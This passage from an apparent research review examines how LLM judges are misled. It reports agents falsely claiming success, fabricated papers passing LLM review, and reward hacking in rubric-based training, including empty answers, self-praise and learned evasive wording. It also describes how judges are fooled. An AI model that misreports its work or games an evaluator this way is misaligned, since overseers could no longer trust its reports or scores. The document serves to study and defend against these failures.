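The warning in the table told judges to base their decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. It helped every judge in the table, but GPT-4o's false positive rate still rose by 18 points. A list of key requirements to check also helped some judges, though less consistently.

Across judges, removing the reasoning or giving a strong warning made rewrites up to 30–40% less likely to turn a "failure" verdict into a "success", but it also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The researchers concluded that these measures mostly made judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented. The "harsh but fair" prompt for EU AI Act documents had the same drawback.

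Taking a majority vote over more judgements helped somewhat. Invented progress caused a relative increase in GPT-4o's false positive rate of nearly 93% with four judgements per run and about 84% with 32.

### Real closing messages had no measurable effect

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested messages that agents had written themselves, unlike the misleading text in the rewriting experiment. The agents had tried to fix reported problems (issues) in open-source software, and each project's own tests determined whether a patch worked.

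Li paired each of 21 agent configurations with each of 100 issues, giving 2,100 pairs. For each pair, the judges assessed the same patch three times, in random order. One version contained only the issue and the patch, another added the agent's closing message, and the third added a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The third version tests whether extra text affects the verdict regardless of its content. The prompt did not warn the judges about trusting the messages.

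The table compares judgements with the agent's own message to judgements without any message.

| Judge | Change in acceptance of failed patches | 95% interval | Change in acceptance of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 points | −4.16 to +0.99 | −0.47 points |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 points | −2.84 to +1.67 | −0.39 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 points | −1.83 to +3.51 | −0.39 points |

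None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the messages about other issues made no detectable difference either. The experiment had about 820 failed patches per judge, enough to make an average increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. This is good evidence that ordinary closing messages are not a major source of error for these judges on this task. The messages also didn't help the judges recognise working patches, so they seem to have added very little information.

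The average effect for Gemini may hide effects that cancel out, since the estimates ranged from −20 points for one agent to +11 for another. A test for differences between agents gave a p-value of 0.03, but the groups were small and Li ran several such tests, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Li's code and individual verdicts are not public, which makes the results harder to check.

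### Why the two experiments might disagree

The most obvious difference is that one experiment used deliberate fabrications and the other used ordinary messages. A rewriter told to invent progress does so throughout a run, whereas a coding agent may just describe the change it made, which the judge can already see in the patch.

But ordinary agents make false claims too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied more than 11,000 trajectories from tau2-bench and AppWorld, two benchmarks that check what an agent actually changed. In parts of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of the runs that failed. The figure was only 3% in its telecom tasks, where the customer also has to take actions, and 75.8% among AppWorld runs in which coding agents explicitly reported their status.

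LLM judges were bad at spotting these false claims. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run of the other kind. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench with any of the five prompting strategies. The judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. Honest messages are therefore not enough to explain Li's result, unless coding agents are much more honest than customer-service agents.

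Detectors based on weighted word counts scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, on tasks not in their training data. The agents' wording therefore contained evidence of false success that the LLM judges missed. The detectors were trained on outcome labels, so they could learn which phrases went with failure. They might stop working if agents changed how they write.

The experiments also differ in how much of the account they changed. *Gaming the Judge* altered the reasoning throughout a run, often over many steps, while Li added one closing message. A repeated false statement may be more persuasive than a single one, and a judge that uses the reasoning to interpret each screenshot may misread the screenshots. In Li's experiment, submitting a patch already implied that the agent thought it had fixed the problem, so a message saying so added little information.

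Newer judges could be more resistant, but that is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-5 mini was used in both experiments and was one of the more robust judges in the first, so the contrast between the two results is smaller for it than for GPT-4o. Testing the same judges on Li's patches with invented messages, such as claims that all the tests had passed, would help separate these explanations.

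### When a judge cannot see the outcome

Another possible explanation is that judges are misled when they can't see the evidence of success. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested part of this idea with an agent that repeatedly edited a website to attract more signups. A program simulated the visitors and calculated signups from four features of the site, including page size and the number of steps to sign up. Neither the agent nor the judge could see the result.

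After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep the change. In one version of the experiment, the decision depended on the agent's own claim. In another, a stronger model read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject any change that lacked evidence. Each version had three runs of six edits. Park and Choi then repeated the experiment with a visible checklist of five requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text.

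| Evaluator | Accepted edits that brought no improvement, signups hidden | Accepted edits that brought no improvement, checklist visible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 50% |
| A stronger model as judge | 44% | 0% |

In the hidden-signup experiment, the agent said all 54 of its edits were improvements, but 56% of them left signups the same or lower. Its claims were therefore no evidence of whether an edit had worked.

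The judge did better than that, but still poorly. The reported rates correspond to accepting 4 of 10 harmful edits and rejecting 3 of 8 helpful ones. In one case, it approved a redesigned page with a list of benefits, calling it clean and easy to use, and simulated signups fell by 23. With the checklist, the judge accepted no harmful edits and rejected no helpful ones.

This supports the idea that a capable judge can fail simply because it lacks the relevant facts, but the evidence is limited because the two tasks also differ in difficulty. Checking whether a page contains an email field is much easier than predicting how visitors will react to it, even for someone with plenty of data about visitors. The hidden measure was also artificial. When the agent removed the email verification step, the judge rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified signups. The simulator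 counted the change as an improvement, but many real businesses would reject it too.

A simpler test gives the same model different evidence about the same work. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs by a scripted customer-service agent. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because its input was identical for both. When the same model checked each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

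Judges need access to evidence, but that doesn't explain why the two main experiments had different results. In the Beppu run, the log and screenshots contained the wrong date, and Gemini still accepted the agent's account. Li's judges could see the patch but not the test results. If judges relied on the agent's account whenever they couldn't see the outcome, the closing messages should have influenced them, but on average they didn't.

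How easy the evidence is to check may matter more than whether it is present. Mohammadi's runs were short and scripted, with one fault each. In the web tasks, a judge had to compare many screenshots with the request, and could instead take its answer from the agent's account. None of these studies varied the difficulty of checking the evidence while keeping everything else the same.

### Stronger agents' failures are harder to reject

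Li's judges made many errors even without the agent's account of its work. In the main experiment, they assessed patches from 35 agent configurations on 250 issues, seeing only the issue and the patch. For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%.

False acceptance rose with the agent's ability. The agents solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues. Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issues, so the pattern could not come from differences in which issues the agents failed. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its relative rate of false acceptance was 0.83 for Gemini, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol. The relative rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the top half of the agents than for the bottom half.

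The judges also recognised a larger share of working patches from stronger agents, but false acceptance increased faster. The judges therefore became worse at telling good patches from bad ones as the agents improved. Error rates measured on an older agent may not hold for its successor.

A plausible reason is that a strong agent's mistakes are subtler. Its patch may handle the case described in the issue but fail on an unusual input, while a weak agent's patch may not address the issue at all. However, the study is observational, and the agents differed in many ways besides ability.

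Some of the failed patches may also have been correct, because software tests can be too narrow. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. It disagreed with the test result for 23% of them, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Correcting for these disagreements lowered the average false positive rates by only 2 to 4 points. No human has yet reviewed the patches, and GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges.

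Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, with an average correlation of 0.94. This replication is useful, but it used the same 250 issues and judges.

The pattern may not hold for every judge and task. In simulated customer service, three of four judges accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures 17 to 23 percentage points more often than the weaker GPT-4o's. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, accepted GPT-4o's failures slightly more often. It also rejected many of Claude's successful conversations, often because Claude had broken a rule against messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn. The benchmark's reward did not depend on that rule, so part of the disagreement between GPT-6 Sol's verdicts and the benchmark's was over what counts as success.

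### Fabricated research papers

A research paper is an agent's account of its own work, and reviewers usually have no other record of the experiments. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented data and no real experiments. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers.

The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The stricter threshold was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. A paper at the looser threshold had an estimated 50% chance of being accepted by human reviewers. The table shows the results for five ways of making a paper more convincing and for all five together.

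| Strategy | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer questioned the paper's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
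| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even the least successful strategy had about the same acceptance rate as real submissions. However, the study can't show how much the wording contributed, because every paper had fabricated results and there was no plainly written version of the same paper for comparison. The most successful strategy changed the claimed results, and a reviewer who believes that a method brings a huge improvement has good reason to recommend the paper. Human reviewers also often trust reported data, and Jiang and colleagues did not test any.

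The reviewers sometimes raised an integrity concern and recommended acceptance anyway. o3 gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of the cases where it raised one, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the range was 50% to 100%, but it rarely raised concerns, so those figures come from only a handful of papers. A written objection is of little use if the final score doesn't reflect it, particularly when software uses only the score.

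Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. With this check added to the normal review, the share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%. Yet the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. These rates cover real and fabricated papers together, so some of the additional acceptances may have been of real papers.

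The models were mostly no better than chance at detecting fabrication. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, where chance was 50%. With 100 papers, only o3's 67% was clearly above chance. When o3 only had to look for fabrication, without writing a review, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 84% of the real ones.

These reviewers date from early 2025, and current models may notice more inconsistencies, but a careful fabrication may contain none. Jiang and colleagues did not include reviewers that can run code or inspect a project's files. Such reviewers could check whether the reported experiments took place.

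## Training a model against a judge that rewards wording

*Gaming the Judge* used a second model to write misleading accounts of an agent's work. When a judge's score is the training reward, such accounts can arise without anyone planning them, because training favours any phrase that raises the score.

### From a rubric to a training signal

For medical advice and other open-ended work that a program cannot check, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have an LLM judge apply it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

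R = Σwₖsₖ / Σwₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding them.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising them to cool it under running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for clear organisation. A clearly organised answer that advises cooling the burn but never mentions a doctor scores 7/10, or 0.7.

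Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that it produces high-reward answers more often. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

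If four answers score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The best answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5. If the best answer had scored only 0.54, its advantage would still be 1.5, because the standard deviation would have shrunk to 0.02. A tiny preference in the judge can therefore have a large effect when the answers are otherwise equal, though it matters much less when they differ widely in quality.

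Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the answer's true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Noise favours a different kind of answer each time, so it slows learning but mostly cancels out. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer has no effect at all, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The harmful kind of bias favours a feature that some answers have and others lack, since it pushes training in the same direction at every step. In these terms, reward hacking means that the average of B rises while the average of r stays flat or falls.

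### A judge with a planted bias

Nobody can observe r and B separately in an ordinary training run. Wang and colleagues solved this problem by planting a bias of known size, in a test environment called CHERRL. They used an ordinary LLM judge's rubric score as the clean reward. Another judge looked for one chosen feature and returned b = 1 if it was present and b = 0 if not. The model trained on

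J_biased = J_clean + 0.5b.

The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so the feature was worth as much as half the rubric.

The researchers tried four features: particular words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, a fixed format, and self-praise. On the instruction-following task, self-praise included statements that the answer had complied with the request, which closely resemble a company's assurance that it takes its obligations seriously.

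They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on instruction following and on medical questions from a benchmark called HealthBench. Four features and two tasks made eight settings, and the model hacked the reward in six. The researchers dated the start of the hacking to the first step at which the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

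| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

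The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with successful answers early in training, before any hacking. Suppose 20 of 100 successful answers and 10 of 100 unsuccessful ones have a reassuring tone. The odds of a reassuring tone are 20/80, or 0.25, among successful answers and 10/90, or about 0.11, among unsuccessful ones, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

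Wang and colleagues found that hacking started sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Their explanation is that a feature that accompanies good work becomes more common as the model learns to do good work, even without the bonus, while the rest of the reward works against the bonus for a feature that accompanies poor work.

Within each task, the three onsets follow the order of the odds ratios, which would happen on both tasks by chance 1 time in 36. But the highest ratio is only 1.09, so none of the features was much more common in good answers. The clearest result is that self-praise, which went with worse answers, took far longer to spread. This is somewhat reassuring, but self-praise did still spread. The tone of company reports may well accompany real achievements, so a judge biased towards it could be easier to exploit.

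The model did not hack the reward for tone in instruction following or for format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for it to discover during the run. How hard a feature was to produce also mattered after the model discovered it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% for format, and the format shortcut spread much more slowly than the others in training.

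The model's real performance suffered. The next table shows its scores on each task, with a separate benchmark, IFBench, for instruction following.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| Bonus for tone | 43.2 | – |
| Bonus for format | – | 27.3 |

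Training with a bonus for self-praise left the model worse at medical questions than before. Training still helped a little when the bonus was for words or tone, but the model missed most of the possible gain.

Another LLM judge could easily have missed some of this damage. The instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM to compare answers, while the model trained with the clean judge scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's evaluator favours some of the same patterns.

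They also built an agent that searches training logs for when hacking began, without access to the clean scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined samples from each step in isolation, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. An answer that ends by praising itself may look harmless unless it is compared with answers from a few hundred steps earlier, when hardly any did so.

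CHERRL shows what effects a judge's bias can have, but not how often real judges have biases this strong. Its bonus was half of the clean scale, whereas ratings rose by only 6% of the scale when Chuang and colleagues had a model rewrite climate disclosures without adding length. But smaller bonuses can still cause hacking. On medical questions, cutting the bonus for particular words from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed hacking from step 91 to step 133 but didn't prevent it. The clean score also came from an LLM, although it differed from two researchers' scores by only 0.095 on average in a small check.

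### Empty answers that real judges accept

Some judges have serious flaws that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was discovered when a training run collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, or word fragments, and contained only the sort of phrase that introduces a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these answers correct, even though it had the reference answer to compare them with.

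The researchers then tested other judges with ten empty answers, including blank spaces, punctuation marks and stock openings. On one set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these answers 51% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%, but o1 accepted one of the stock openings on about 11% of the questions in another set.

Newer judges also vary in how often they accept empty answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two Qwen models released in 2026 as judges on maths problems. One accepted a single stray symbol as the answer to 85% of the problems, while the other accepted each empty answer on at most 1.5%.

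### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A list of a judge's flaws doesn't show which of them training will find. The judge can reward an empty answer only if the model happens to produce it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combined two measurements that a developer can make before training:

exposure = N × p × FPR.

Here N is the number of answers per training step, which was 256 in their experiments. The model's propensity, p, is the share of its answers that follow a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of such answers that the judge rewards at each step.

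The table gives an invented example for a model that is about to train on maths problems.

| Kind of empty answer | Share of the model's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim that the answer is correct | 2.0% | 60% | 3.1 |
| Text that poses as a system message | 3.0% | 20% | 1.5 |
| The opening of a solution and nothing more | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The bare claim has the highest exposure (256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1), so the model should exploit it first. A developer would have worried most about the solution openings after checking only the judge, or about the fake system messages after checking only the model.

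Lyu and colleagues tested this idea with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, seven judges and 14 kinds of empty answer. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in 2.

Patterns with twice the exposure also took off in about half as many steps, as would happen if the model needed a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples to learn each pattern. The model received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before that pattern took off.

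A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether it was safe to use as a source of reward. On ordinary answers from the model being trained, one judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model being trained learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. Ordinary answers contained almost none of the patterns that led to this exploitation.

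The model exploited flaws only on hard problems, perhaps because the advantage formula rewards an accepted answer more when few others in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each accepted answer gets only about 0.5. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only success in its group. This could be a particular danger for judges of compliance, since it may be easier for a model to write that it met a demanding standard than to meet it. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

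Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first, and another can replace it later. Once most answers in a group are bare claims, an opening that the judge accepts more often will score above the group's average and start to spread. Lyu and colleagues saw this in several runs. A pattern also gains little if the judge accepts it about as often as the model's other answers. The prediction failed in one run for this reason, because the pattern with the highest exposure had a false positive rate of 30%, barely above the 26% of all answers that the judge accepted at the start.

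These experiments depended on seeding, which means adding the patterns to the model's training data beforehand. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns, far too few for the model to exploit one in a run of this length. In the main runs, the researchers replaced about a quarter of the examples in an earlier round of training with empty answers. In three pairs of runs comparing seeded and unseeded models, only the seeded models exploited the judge.

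The 12 successful predictions are also less independent than they look, because the runs started from only three seeded models. In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Lyu and colleagues seeded just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from either the false positive rate or the propensity. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the result correctly in all six runs, each with its own starting model.

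The results show which known pattern prevails once a small model already produces it, but not how often a larger model would find a pattern that nobody had listed. Lyu and colleagues could also count empty answers with fixed rules. A confident tone or a vague promise is harder to count, and a judge may reward it only slightly. Applying the measure to rubrics for open-ended writing would first require a reliable way to measure those features.

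### Rubric training without planted flaws

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, without planting anything in either model. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly accepted and asked three much stronger models whether the answers met them. The share of newly accepted criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end for medical questions, and from 63% to 75% for scientific ones.

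More and more of what the model learned was therefore how to satisfy GPT-4o-mini. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on medical questions. The three stronger judges could also be wrong, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly ordinary reading errors. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or were merely on the right general topic. For example, a judge might accept an answer that names a drug when the criterion also requires the dose. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistake about one seventh as often. With that judge, the share of wrongly accepted new criteria stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow over training.

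When strong models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers even to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less concise, relevant and accurate. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular items, so a longer answer with more claims could score well even if some of the claims were wrong. Completeness scores for AI developers' documentation have a similar weakness. The decline was only correlated with the rubric's design, so the design may not have caused it.

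In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the decline during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rrubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on medical questions from another source. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

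The difference between the two judges' scores is weak evidence on its own, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge could have become less accurate as the answers changed. However, Yang and colleagues also found that the answers became more uniform and template-like, as they would if the model had learned a few tricks that worked everywhere.

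### A model that learned to announce disclosures

A model can also learn phrases that make its answers sound honest. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that gave them an incentive to hide an awkward fact. In one, a museum's curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala, and the assistant has information that a prized vase is probably a counterfeit. A truthful answer mentions this rather than concealing it.

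To prepare the training labels, the researchers ran a lie detector on the model's internal activations. If the detector flagged a lie, a simulated careful labeller gave the lie a low score, but if the detector missed it, a simulated careless labeller scored the lie above the truth. The researchers then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to supply the reward for a variant of GRPO.

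The method worked better with larger models. When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% from one with 405 billion.

The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to open nearly every answer with an expression of regret and an announcement that it had something to disclose. Many of these answers were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had found an opening that earned a high reward regardless of what followed. This explanation is plausible because truthful answers in the training data often contained disclosures, and the reward model may have learned to reward the announcement as well as the disclosure.

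The researchers didn't remove the opening to see whether the reward fell, so their explanation is a guess. GPT-4o also produced the description of the pattern, by summarising batches of answers. In the Llama models, it found only milder habits, such as stock openings and offers of further information. Still, once nearly every answer opens with the same announcement, users can't rely on it to tell which answers contain a real disclosure. Similarly, specific writing no longer helped identify compliers among the 100 hypothetical firms once compliers and non-compliers used it equally.

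In the same study, training made some lies harder for an LLM judge to recognise. The researchers compared two sets of instructions for the judge on 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before training, the judge called 23.5% of the answers deceptive under the simpler instructions and 30.0% under the stricter ones. After training with a detector that caught only 70% of lies, the figures were 57.5% and 74.0%. A person read the 33 answers from the trained model on which the verdicts differed, and agreed with the stricter instructions' verdict on 28.

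Many of these lies relied on omission or euphemism. In one, the assistant knew that an algorithm gave marginalised communities a smaller share of resources, but described the algorithm's effects on fairness as "limited by operational constraints". The experiment shows that a model can learn evasive wording from a reward that favours it, without being told to be evasive. Because the experiment deliberately rewarded lies that the detector missed, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would teach a model to write this way.

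### Limiting the damage

Developers can repair the judge, change the reward during training or restrict how the model learns. Zhao and colleagues trained new judges with 20,000 added examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled "no". These judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers and still agreed well with people on ordinary answers (the smaller judge had a kappa of 0.90). This repair is effective for a known flaw, but negative examples would be much harder to collect for a subtler fault, such as a preference for confident prose. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

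Yang and colleagues changed the reward by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick could raise it every time. On science questions, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, according to the stronger judge. On medical questions, the score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Scores still fell from their peaks, but by less. A developer who knew when to stop training could have done at least as well with the ordinary method, but finding that point required the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much to run.

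The traditional safeguard is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which the developers of CALLM, the model that assesses modern slavery statements, also had to strengthen. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different penalty. The gradient measures how sharply the expected reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The researchers argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks, where an odd piece of formatting earns a high score but a nearly identical answer does not. Their method maximises

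J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected reward, ‖∇J‖ is the size of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the model towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate.

They tested the method on grade-school maths problems, using a small LLM judge that could see the correct answers. The table shows the share of test problems that two Qwen2.5 models solved.

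| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| LLM judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge, penalty for drifting | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks the answer, gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger model almost completely lost its ability to solve the problems. It is unclear how far the gradient penalty helps beyond small models and maths. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong. A judge's general preference for fluent or reassuring prose might create such a region, because many similar answers would receive the same undeserved credit.

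## Tests that separate wording from substance

Developers can use seven procedures to check for this kind of undeserved credit before training a model against a judge, and regulators can use them before relying on an evaluator's scores. The easiest reuse existing labels and take an afternoon, while the hardest require someone to find out what a company or an agent actually did.

### Baselines that see too little to judge

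The quickest check is to train a simple classifier on features that cannot establish compliance, such as keywords, document length or the author's name. If it scores almost as well as the evaluator, predicting the labels takes little more than those features.

This check became well known in 2018 through research on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that never saw the premise. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a standard dataset, where always giving the most common answer scores 34%. On a second dataset, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common answer. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the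 hypotheses often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody", and their hypotheses that left the question open tended to be longer. Researchers now call such a classifier a partial-input baseline.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their baseline had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. One strong model scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Developers of compliance classifiers could report the same split. Deleting the easy examples works less well because it can create new clues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two answers.

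Baselines using only word counts have nearly matched a trained model on climate specificity, and few of the works that Calamai and colleagues surveyed reported the margins of error needed to tell whether a model had really beaten such a baseline. A baseline given only the company's name, sector and year is just as easy to build, and would show how well an evaluator could perform by relying on reputation.

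An evaluator may rely on shortcuts even when a classifier that sees only one part of the input performs poorly, because some shortcuts need two parts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI, where adding a single word of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard. An LLM judge that receives both a rule and a company's statement could have a similar weakness if it favours statements that repeat the rule's words.

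A strong partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the full input may not use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this argument.

The equivalent test for an existing evaluator is to delete part of its input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models that score solutions to maths problems. Using a small reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the question was deleted from the model's input. A worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the question, so this small drop doesn't show that the model ignored the question when it was included. When the researchers kept the question but changed its numbers, the scores moved much more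 than when they deleted it, which shows that the reward models did use the question.

### Rewriting crossed with changes of fact

A rewrite test changes a document's wording but keeps its facts fixed. An evaluator that gives every document 50 points would pass, so the test also needs a second part that changes the facts without changing the wording. Combining the two changes produces four versions of each document. The table gives invented scores for one company.

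| | Plain wording | Polished wording | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad record | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Good record | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Effect of the better record | +20 | +17 | |

The average effect of wording is (15 + 12)/2, or 13.5 points, and the average effect of substance is (20 + 17)/2, or 18.5. Polishing the report of a bad record closes three quarters of the 20-point gap between the two plain texts.

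How much harm this does depends on the pass mark and on which companies polish their reports. With a pass mark of 58, all four verdicts are right, but with a pass mark of 50, the bad record passes with a polished report. The gap between good and bad records shrinks from 20 points to 17 if every company polishes its report, but to 5 if only the companies with bad records do. With a gap of 5 points, ordinary noise in the scores could easily rank a bad record above a good one.

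The difficulty lies in changing the wording and nothing else. An LLM that receives an instruction to change one feature often changes others too, such as spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. For a plain original y, they estimate the effect of polish as

R(polished(y)) − R(plain(polished(y))),

where R is the evaluator's score. Both texts have now been through the LLM, so its side effects should cancel out.

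One demonstration of the method used film reviews that began with a vowel and had typos added. GPT-4o rewrote each review so that it no longer began with a vowel. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel and again scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

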